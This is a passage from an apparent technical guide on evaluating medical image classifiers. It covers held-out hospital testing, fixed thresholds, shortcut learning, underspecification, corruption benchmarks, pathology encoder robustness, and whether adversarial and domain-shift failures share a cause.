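The tester needs labelled images from several hospitals and follows four steps:

1. Divide the images by patient, as CheXNet's developers did.
2. Set aside at least one whole hospital. Its images play no part in training or in choosing between versions of the model.
3. Choose the decision threshold on validation images from the training hospitals, and keep it for every test.
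4. Report the AUC, sensitivity, specificity and calibration for each hospital separately.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it doesn't flag. Calibration is how closely the scores match actual risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients who score 0.2 have the disease. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration or performance at any particular threshold.

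A hospital that tests a commercial model should ask the vendor where the training images came from, since a public collection may include images of the hospital's own patients. A hospital with several types of scanner should also report the results for each type.

The number of patients with the disease limits how precise the result can be. With 100 such patients, a measured sensitivity of 70% is compatible with a true sensitivity between about 60% and 78%. With 39, the number of pneumonia images that Zech and colleagues had from Indiana, the range is about 55% to 82%. If 1% of patients have the disease, the tester needs around 10,000 images to get 100 cases.

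### Why the threshold has to stay fixed

Suppose a model flags every X-ray that scores 0.5 or more. At the hospital where its developers trained it, it flags 90 of every 100 patients with pneumonia and 20 of every 100 without. A second hospital has similar patients, but its scanner produces slightly paler images, which lowers every score by 20%. The model flags a patient there only if their X-ray would have scored at least 0.625 on the first hospital's scanner. If 20 of every 100 pneumonia patients would have scored between 0.5 and 0.625 on that scanner, the model misses them at the second hospital.

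| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 80% | 92% |
| Missed cases per 100 patients with pneumonia | 10 | 30 |
| Accuracy, if 10% of patients have pneumonia | 81% | 90% |

Multiplying every score by 0.8 doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays the same. Accuracy improves because healthy patients are more common and the model raises fewer false alarms about them. The model misses three times as many cases, but someone who read only the first and last rows would conclude that it had transferred well.

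If the tester lowered the threshold to 0.4 at the second hospital, sensitivity would return to 90% and specificity to 80%. This is a reasonable fix, but it requires labelled images from the new hospital. If the tester applies it without reporting it, the results don't measure how the model would perform on its first day there.

Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test set, one that gave a sensitivity of at least 95%, to imitate a screening programme. Their results therefore can't show how many cases a fixed threshold would have missed, and poor performance appears as false alarms instead.

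### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech and colleagues trained networks of CheXNet's design on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ChestX-ray14 collection, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They kept X-rays from a third source, a network of hospitals in Indiana, for testing. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both | Tested on Indiana |
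|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The researchers made five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. In three of them, performance was clearly worse at the unfamiliar hospital. In the other two, the single-hospital models did slightly worse in Indiana, but with only 39 cases the difference could be due to chance.

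Even so, the Mount Sinai model would have been useless for screening in Indiana. To find 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases, it had to flag 91% of the X-rays without pneumonia, which is about 3,400 false alarms. At Mount Sinai, a similar sensitivity meant flagging 57% of the X-rays without pneumonia. The 91% figure is uncertain because the threshold depended on one or two pneumonia patients with low scores.

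The highest AUC in the table, 0.931, is misleading because the model trained on both hospitals did no better at either one than a model trained there alone. The high AUC came from mixing the two sets of images, since 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH ones.

Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images, and NIH supplied about 80% of the images without pneumonia. The AUC measures how often a program ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. In 73% of such pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so a program that knew only the hospital would rank them correctly. In another 25%, both patients come from the same hospital, and the program would be right half the time by guessing. Its AUC would therefore be about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for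 such a program on their test images.

### Could the network tell the hospitals apart?

A network can use this shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital from the X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left and right. Cropping out the marker wouldn't have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each sufficient to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

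The problem also exists inside a single hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could have used the type of machine as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

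Zech and colleagues tested whether a model that can recognise the hospital also uses it to diagnose pneumonia. They built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only how those cases were split between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
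|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis, the AUC rose on mixed images from the two training hospitals and fell on images from Indiana, where the clue was useless. The Indiana values have wide margins of error, but the growing gap between the last two columns is strong evidence that the networks were using the hospital to make their predictions.

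This doesn't explain every drop in performance. Mount Sinai's X-rays came mostly from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The labels also differed, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. Asking the same radiologists to relabel a sample from each hospital would show how much the difference in labelling matters.

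Calibration degraded most. On a plot of observed against predicted risk, the ideal slope is 1. The Mount Sinai model had a slope of 0.047 on NIH images, so large differences in its scores corresponded to almost no difference in actual risk. The NIH model had a slope of 10.4 on Mount Sinai images, so small differences in its scores corresponded to large differences in actual risk. A doctor who read either model's scores as probabilities at the other hospital would badly misjudge patients' risk.

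### Same training, different behaviour

In the pooled pneumonia data, the hospital predicted the disease, so any network trained on the data could improve its predictions there by learning that shortcut. But training data don't fully explain how networks fail. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found that networks trained in the same way on the same images often fail differently.

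They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test images but behave differently elsewhere. To detect this, they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights, among other things. They then ran stress tests, each of which checks one expected behaviour on specially chosen images. A stress test might compare the model's performance across groups of patients, use images from a different device, or alter an image and check whether the model's answer changes.

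The effect is easiest to measure on everyday photographs. Fifty ResNet-50 networks had an average accuracy of 75.9% on unaltered photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on unaltered photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, using photographs from the United States and India. The models differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. The researchers tested them on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 images from a type of camera missing from the training data. AUC varied more from model to model on the new camera than on the ordinary test images, and the smaller number of images is unlikely to be the reason (p = 0.007). Two of the models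 had almost the same calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

The researchers plotted the variation relative to the ordinary test set without giving the AUC values, so it's hard to judge how much the variation would matter to patients. They also tested only one unfamiliar camera. A similar experiment with ten skin models was less conclusive. Accuracy varied between models more than chance would predict for one skin type (p = 0.03), but chance could explain the variation for the other three types analysed.

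An external test result applies only to the set of parameters that was tested, so the hospital needs to repeat the test if the vendor retrains the model, even on the same images. A developer with ten equally accurate models can use data from an outside hospital to choose the best one, but must then use a different hospital for the final measurement, because the first hospital's data influenced the choice.

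### Degrading images on purpose

Images from other hospitals are hard to obtain, and they usually differ in several ways at once. A corruption benchmark consists of ordinary test images degraded in known ways, so testers can see which kinds of damage a model tolerates. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built one, *MedMNIST-C*, from 12 public datasets covering nine types of imaging, with images of 224 by 224 pixels.

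The corruptions depend on the type of image. Tissue images get air bubbles and stain deposits, skin photographs get the dark corners and printed characters that a skin camera can leave, and X-rays get noise and changes in contrast. Every dataset also gets JPEG compression and pixelation. Each corruption has five levels of severity. To change brightness, for example, the software might multiply pixel values by 1.1 at the first level and 1.9 at the fifth.

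The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so that a common diagnosis can't dominate the result. The balanced error is 1 minus the balanced accuracy. For each corruption, Di Salvo and colleagues add up a model's balanced errors at the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an old network used as a reference. They also calculate a relative error, which first subtracts the error on unaltered images.

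Suppose a model's errors at the five levels are 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, and AlexNet's are 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%. The sums are 150 and 200, so the model scores 75, the first sum as a percentage of the second. A score of 100 would match AlexNet. If the model's error on unaltered images is 15% and AlexNet's is 25%, subtracting these from each model's five errors leaves a sum of 75 for both. The relative score is then 100, because altering the images adds the same amount to both models' errors, even though the model makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet.

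The table gives the averages over all 12 datasets.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, unaltered | Balanced accuracy, corrupted | Drop (points) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 | 166 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 | 148 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 | 114 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 | 60 |

VGG16 did best on unaltered images, but ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, lost far less accuracy on corrupted ones than any other network. Which network came last depends on the measure. DenseNet-121 lost more percentage points than ResNet-50 but has a better relative error. Relative error is calculated by dividing a network's loss of accuracy by AlexNet's for each corruption, then averaging the results, so a corruption that hardly affects AlexNet can weigh heavily in the final score. The plain accuracies for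 the corruptions that occur at the hospital in question are a safer guide.

Developers can also train a model on the corruptions that a benchmark uses. When Di Salvo and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18, its average AUC on corrupted images rose by 0.092 from 0.841. When they excluded the tested category from training, so that a model tested on blur was not trained on blur, the gain was only 0.040, about the same as with a general-purpose method. Before accepting a good benchmark score, a buyer should ask whether the developer trained on the same corruptions.

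### Average damage and worst-case damage

A corruption test at five fixed levels covers only a few of the changes that could occur. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a random change, within stated limits, leaves the model's answer correct. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define it for a single image roughly as follows:

R(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, for a random δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

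The symbols are the same as in the formula for attacks, except that γ (gamma) is the perturbation budget. This measure takes an average over all δ, while an attacker searches for the most damaging one. To estimate it, the tester generates many random changes, runs the model on each altered image and counts the correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues measured probabilistic robustness for two networks that sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of unaltered images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.0% for changes in colour saturation, 76.8% for darkening, 66.0% for defocus, 62.8% for brightening and 40.2% for motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on unaltered images and more robust to defocus (72.3%), but only about as robust to motion blur (40.7%) and saturation changes (76.9%).

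These numbers should be compared with 90.7%, not 100%, because the formula also counts images that the model got wrong before any change. The short July 2026 paper covers one dataset and two older networks. It doesn't list how strong each corruption could be, which greatly affects an average. A test that includes severe blur as often as mild blur will give a low score to a model that works well at a hospital where severe blur is rare. The random changes should match the hospital's own records of image quality as far as possible.

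A model can do very well on average and still fail in the worst case. In the linear toy model from the section on worst-case attacks, FGSM changed one patient's diagnosis with a budget of one grey level. A random change with the same budget would have to move the model's sum about 170 times further than usual to change the diagnosis, so the probabilistic robustness for this patient is practically 100%.

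An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Imagine two models tested on 1,000 images, both with a probabilistic robustness of 95%. The first fails only on the same 50 images, whatever the change. The second fails on each image for one in 20 random changes. The two perform equally well on average in ordinary use, but an attacker who chooses the worst change for each image could reduce the second model's accuracy to zero, while the first model's would stay at 95%.

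Whether average or worst-case performance matters more depends on the threat model. For a hospital triage tool, the average is closer to what patients will experience. When an insurer checks photographs, the doctor chooses how they are altered, so the worst case matters more. For simple corruptions, the tester can easily report both. Brightness is a single number, for example, so the tester can try 50 settings across the allowed range and record the average and worst results for each image.

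Random testing gives weak evidence about rare failures. If a model answers correctly on all 300 randomly altered copies of an image, its true failure rate on such alterations could still be as high as about 1% (the upper 95% confidence bound).

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Images from different pathology laboratories look slightly different because each laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue in its own way. The encoders behind newer pathology tools learn these differences along with the biology. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten public encoders on 2,000 small images covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. Using features from Phikon-v2, one of the ten, a simple classifier identified the correct centre for 99.3% of images but the correct cancer for 83.0%.

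The researchers introduced a robustness index to compare how strongly the cancer and the centre influence a model's features. For each image, they find the 50 others with the most similar features and count how many show the same cancer and how many come from the same centre. They total each count over all images and divide the first total by the second. If a typical image has 30 neighbours with the same cancer and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

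Even an encoder that produced random numbers would have an index of about 1, because cancers and centres are spread through this dataset in the same proportions. The index is useful only alongside a measure of how well the encoder recognises the disease.

De Jong and colleagues also found that the signatures cause mistakes. They looked at images that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the image, compared with the 20% expected if the centre had no influence.

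Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the work to 20 encoders and 34 centres and named the benchmark PathoROB. Their version of the index counts only neighbours that share either the image's biology or its centre, but not both. It is the proportion of these that share the biology, so it runs from 0 to 1. An image with two neighbours that share only its biology and one that shares only its centre contributes two out of three. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, cites average scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 encoders. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, one model confidently classified a clearly malignant image as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

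The newer index also has a weakness, because its score leaves out many images. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that these images have no neighbours of the two kinds the index counts. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images, only 10% to 46% of images contributed, depending on the encoder. Two encoders' scores can therefore describe different sets of images.

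Grisi and colleagues propose a margin that is defined for every image. It compares the image's distance to the five nearest images that have the same biology but come from other centres against its distance to the five nearest that have different biology but come from the same centre. A negative margin means the centre outweighs the biology for that image. The table combines their results with index values from *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026).

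| Encoder | Index, mixed cancers (TCGA) | Index, oesophagus (Tolkach) | Index, lymph nodes (Camelyon) | Camelyon images that count | Camelyon images with zero or negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 31% | 13% |
| UNI2-h | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 13% | 37% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 14% | 47% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 17% | 93% |

An encoder can look fairly robust on one collection and very poor on another, so an average over collections is an unreliable guide to any one use. The ranking of encoders is more stable. On Camelyon, the margin and the index rank the encoders in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.95), despite the missing images. But even for Virchow2, the centre matters at least as much as the biology in about one image in eight.

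Studies differ somewhat on whether bigger encoders will solve this. Kömen and colleagues found that encoders trained on more data tended to be more robust. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested 12 encoders under 11 realistic kinds of image damage and found that medium-sized ones did as well as larger ones or better. These findings can both be true, since the first is about the amount of training data and the second is about the number of parameters. Further training may help more. Filiot and colleagues used it to raise the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87, without training on images from any of the Camelyon centres. They work for Waiv, which developed the method, so an independent test would be valuable.

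A model whose encoder has a good index still needs to be tested as a whole, because the classifier on top of the encoder may or may not use the hospital's signature. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared seven models on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour. Even the best lost 6–10% of accuracy on slides stained at several other institutions. Adding a small number of slides from those institutions to the classifier's training data removed much of the loss.

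## Finding out whether attacks and domain shift expose the same weakness

Testing a model at other hospitals requires labelled images that are hard to obtain, but testers can run an attack on images they already have. If both tests exposed the same weakness, testers could use attacks to predict how the model would perform elsewhere, and one remedy might solve both problems. Experiments so far suggest that failures under attack partly share a cause with failures on some kinds of corrupted images. There is much less evidence that they share a cause with failures at new hospitals.

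### The case for a common cause

A network will use any pattern that lowers its training loss, and some of these patterns may be so faint that a change of a few grey levels can reverse them. Blur, compression or a different scanner might also erase these patterns, so a model that relied on them would fail under both attack and domain shift.

This argument covers only some of the patterns a model might use, as these examples show.

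| Pattern | Could a tiny perturbation reverse it? | Would it change at another hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise texture from one type of scanner | Yes | Yes |
| Metal marker in the corner of an X-ray | No | Yes |
| Faint tissue texture caused by the disease | Yes | Probably not |
| Large, clearly visible tumour | No | Probably not |

Only a model that relied on the scanner texture would fail both tests. Zech and colleagues' network recognised the hospital partly from the metal marker. A model that used this marker to diagnose pneumonia could withstand small perturbations and still fail at a hospital with different markers. If a model used the tissue texture instead, it could work well at every hospital but fail completely under attack.

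### Useful features that are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that models are vulnerable to attack because they learn nonrobust features. In their definition, a feature is any calculation f that turns an image x into a number, on a scale where its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The label y is +1 for one class, such as sick patients, and −1 for the other. The two conditions are roughly:

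useful: average of y × f(x) is above 0

robust: average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) that any allowed δ can produce is above 0

A useful feature tends to be positive for sick patients and negative for healthy ones. A robust feature still does so after an attacker chooses the worst perturbation δ for each image. Suppose the average of y × f(x) is 0.3 on unaltered images, and an attacker can lower the value by 0.5 on every image. The average becomes −0.2, so the feature now tends to point to the wrong diagnosis and counts as nonrobust. If a smaller budget let the attacker lower the value by only 0.1, the average would be 0.2 and the same feature would count as robust.

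To show that networks really use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and followed these steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. Choose a new class for each photograph, and perturb the photograph until the network gives that answer.
3. Label the photograph with the new class, so that a picture of a dog might have the label "ship".
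4. Train a new network on the relabelled photographs and test it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

When they chose the new classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original set and 10% for guessing. They also tried assigning the new classes by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a ship. The visible content then predicts the wrong label, and a network that learned only from it would get nearly every test photograph wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new class.

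This could also explain why perturbations transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with fixed labels. Perturbations from the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from this set. Bortsova and colleagues' eye models fit this explanation, since perturbations transferred between them even when the surrogate was trained on data from different patients and both models started from random weights.

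### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

Some adversarial examples have a different cause. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) computed perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same photographs. These perturbations fooled that network 98.6% of the time, but newly trained networks only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled new networks 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, using a fixed rule to assign the new labels. A new network trained on PGD perturbations classified 23.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but one trained on Nakkiran's perturbations classified only 2.5% correctly, so those perturbations had taught it nothing useful about the real classes.

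Nakkiran also produced the weakness in a task with no faint patterns to learn. Each image was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little random noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after one pass through them. Once it had been trained until it fitted nearly all of them, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel, or about 1.3 grey levels, made it fail on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to change its answer abruptly around individual images, which an attacker could exploit.

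Medical datasets often have wrong labels too, including some that software assigned to images in ChestX-ray8. A chest X-ray model might therefore be easy to attack partly because it memorised these errors. Developers could check this by having radiologists correct the labels of a training set, then comparing how easy it is to attack models trained on the old and corrected labels.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such "bugs" exist and said they never claimed that nonrobust features were the only cause. Fixing the bugs would still leave the nonrobust features. This is a fair answer, but Nakkiran also criticised the definition. For any robust feature, someone can construct a nonrobust one that gives the same values on all real images and differs only on altered ones. Every dataset therefore has nonrobust features by this definition, and the real evidence comes from the relabelling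 experiments.

Those experiments don't fully exclude robust features. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift it slightly towards the new class. When the new labels are random, the visible content no longer predicts them, so even this slight shift gives a network something to learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with a linear classifier that could use only robust features. Its accuracy was 23.5% after training on the randomly labelled photographs and 6.8% after training on those with fixed labels, compared with 10% for guessing. The fixed-label experiment is therefore more trustworthy. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10, so the leak may account for a larger share than Goh suggests.

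The debate continues, as the title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) indicates. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

A tester can get some idea of whether a weakness comes from the data or from the particular model by training a few more models on similar data. If perturbations computed on the model under test also fool the new models, they probably exploit patterns in the data. If they fool only the model under test, the cause is more likely something specific to that model, and retraining might remove those failures while creating others.

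### Nonrobust features in medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The tasks were classifying bowel tissue, retinal scans and organs on CT scans, and detecting disease on chest X-rays and breast ultrasound images. For each task, they trained a network from random weights and kept the training images that it classified correctly. They chose a random target class for each image and used 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 4/255, to perturb the image towards that class. They then trained a second network of the same design on the perturbed images, labelled with their target classes.

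On unaltered bowel tissue, the second network reached a balanced accuracy of 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing among nine classes. On chest X-rays it reached 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It also scored well above chance on the other three tasks. Doubling the budget to 8/255 changed the figures but not this overall result.

Goh's objection applies here because the targets were random. Some of the 59.2% may come from slight shifts in robust features, and Mouton and colleagues did not run a version with fixed labels. The X-ray result could be stronger evidence because, with two classes, choosing a target that differs from the original class reverses every label, so the visible signs of pneumonia would all point to the wrong label. But the paper doesn't make clear whether an image could keep its original class.

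To find out how well a model does without nonrobust features, the researchers also used adversarial training, which discourages a model from relying on patterns that a perturbation can reverse. They tested the models on unaltered images, on images attacked with AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, and on the corrupted images of MedMNIST-C. The table gives balanced accuracy for two of the tasks.

| Images | Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Corrupted |
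|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | Ordinary | 88.6% | about 0% | 24.9% |
| Bowel tissue | Adversarial | 76.1% | 57.5% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | about 0% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 59.0% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training made the models less accurate on unaltered images but much more accurate on corrupted ones, although their training included none of these corruptions. This is the best direct evidence in medical imaging that failures under attack and under corruption share a cause. According to Mouton and colleagues, relying on nonrobust features raised accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points and lowered it on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points in most tasks.

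Chest X-rays were the exception, because adversarial training did not give the best result on corrupted images and the network trained only on nonrobust features did well. An attacker could easily reverse these features, but they survived noise, blur and compression, much like the tissue texture in the earlier example. A feature that is vulnerable to attack can therefore still be reliable in ordinary use.

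Mouton and colleagues' ordinary models also did unusually badly on corrupted images. On retinal scans, the ordinary model scored 27.7%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among the four classes. These models lost 64 percentage points on bowel tissue and 55 on retinal scans, while Di Salvo and colleagues' networks lost between 7 and 20 points on average across the 12 MedMNIST-C datasets. One possible reason is image size, since Mouton and colleagues shrank their images to 32 by 32 pixels and Di Salvo and colleagues used 224 by 224. Adversarial training might help less when a model starts out less fragile.

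The researchers also didn't train a model on corrupted images for comparison, and they acknowledge that doing so could have narrowed the gap. Adversarial training changes how a network responds to images in general, and it may help against noise just by making the network less sensitive to small differences between pixels. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from removing nonrobust features. All the corruptions were artificial, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training would help at another hospital.

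### Why resisting attacks didn't help with contrast

If one weakness caused both kinds of failure, a model trained to resist attacks should also handle changes in contrast better. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, found that models with adversarial training alone remained sensitive to such changes. They used 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from lung ultrasound videos. They raised the contrast of all three kinds of image, and also lowered it for ultrasound because pressing too hard with the probe can reduce contrast.

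They measured the effect of contrast with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, so a lower score is better. If a model predicts a 0.9 probability of cancer, the squared difference is 0.01 for a patient who has cancer and 0.81 for a healthy patient.

The X-ray result is the most informative. Adversarial training gave the best accuracy under strong attacks, but the model's Brier score was still sensitive to higher contrast. On mammograms, adversarial training improved accuracy under attack by no more than 5 percentage points over ordinary training for most budgets. That model had hardly learned to resist attacks, so its poor results at high contrast are weak evidence for or against a common cause.

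One simple explanation is the size of the changes. Raising an X-ray's contrast by half around a middle grey of 128 changes a pixel value of 200 to 236, a difference of 36 grey levels. Training against perturbations of four grey levels gives no guarantee about a change nine times as large, even if the change is smooth and a radiologist could still read the image easily.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also developed a combined method, robust training with data augmentation (RTDA). It trains the model to classify attacked images correctly and penalises it for giving different answers to the original, contrast-adjusted and attacked versions of an image. The results were good but not the best everywhere:

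| Images | Under attack | After the contrast change |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Adversarial training alone was 3 to 5 points better at larger budgets | RTDA kept a low Brier score, though training aimed only at contrast handled the change better |
| Mammograms | RTDA did best up to a budget of 8 | Only ordinary training with added high-contrast images did better |
| Lung ultrasound | Adversarial training alone did better, but RTDA stayed above 70% accuracy | Two methods that also used contrast changes did better |

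RTDA needed two kinds of training image to protect against two kinds of change, which suggests that adversarial training and contrast training address at least partly different weaknesses. The contrast result may overstate the benefit in practice, because the researchers applied the same kinds of contrast change in training and in testing. In Di Salvo and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of training on corruptions fell by more than half when they left the tested category out of training. The ultrasound results need extra caution because the RTDA paper doesn't report whether frames from the same video could appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the test too easy.

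These findings are compatible with those of Mouton and colleagues, who averaged over many corruptions, including noise, blur, compression and contrast. Their average could rise if adversarial training helped with fine-grained damage, even if it did little for broad changes in brightness or contrast. Testers should therefore check the result for each corruption separately.

### What happened with photographs

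The broadest comparison of artificial and natural changes uses everyday photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as noise, blur and PGD attacks. Others used new, unaltered photographs, including those in ImageNetV2, a later test set that follows the original ImageNet procedure.

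Models that are more accurate on the original photographs are usually more accurate on new ones too, so a higher score on the new photographs may not reflect robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as a model's accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy that ordinary models with the same original accuracy typically reach on them. For example, suppose ordinary models typically fall from 80% to 68% and from 90% to 78%. Model A, which falls from 80% to 75%, then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and model B, which falls from 90% to 76%, has one of −2 points, although B is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs.

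They also defined relative robustness, which is how much a protective method changes a model's accuracy on the new photographs. A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both sets of photographs.

Effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For attacks the correlation was −0.05, so a model's resistance to attack didn't help predict whether it would do better than expected on new photographs. Taori and colleagues point out that averages could hide cases where a particular corruption predicts a particular natural change. Brightness and blur were better predictors than most corruptions, but training on them didn't produce substantial effective robustness on new photographs.

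A common cause is more plausible in two exceptions. The first was a test on neighbouring video frames that look almost identical to a person, scored by the model's worst answer among them. Adversarially trained models had an effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points on the two video collections. But their relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points on average for ResNet-50 models, so ordinary models still classified more of the difficult frames correctly. The second exception was ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points there, so it classified more of these images correctly than an ordinary model.

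Measured by relative robustness, Mouton and colleagues' adversarially trained models gained 21 points on corrupted images of bowel tissue and 33 on corrupted retinal scans. The study doesn't compare these results with performance under natural changes. The photograph results are a good reason not to assume that the gain would carry over to another hospital, but they don't prove that it wouldn't, because scanners and staining vary in different ways from collections of photographs.

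### Small datasets and narrow ones

Medical datasets may make both weaknesses worse. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning to resist attacks can require far more examples than learning to classify unaltered images. In their model of the data, each pixel's average value differs slightly between two classes, and random noise hides most of this difference.

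A model trained on only a few examples has weak evidence about how each pixel relates to the label. When it classifies an unaltered image, it adds up the evidence from thousands of pixels, and the errors mostly cancel. An attacker can change every pixel slightly in the direction that counteracts what the model has learned about it, and these small changes add up, as in the earlier linear toy model.

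In the simplest case, one training example is enough to classify 99% of unaltered images correctly. For a fixed perturbation budget, the number of examples needed to resist attacks grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels, apart from a logarithmic factor. That square root is 224 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, though the theorem doesn't specify the exact multiple. Because the theorem applies to every learning method, a better algorithm couldn't avoid the need for more data.

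The result depends on the type of image. If every pixel is either fully black or fully white, rounding each pixel to the nearer value removes the perturbation, and the model needs no extra training examples. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar step helped with handwritten digits but made no significant difference for CIFAR-10 photographs. Rounding would be a poor choice for X-rays, where faint shades of grey can be signs of disease.

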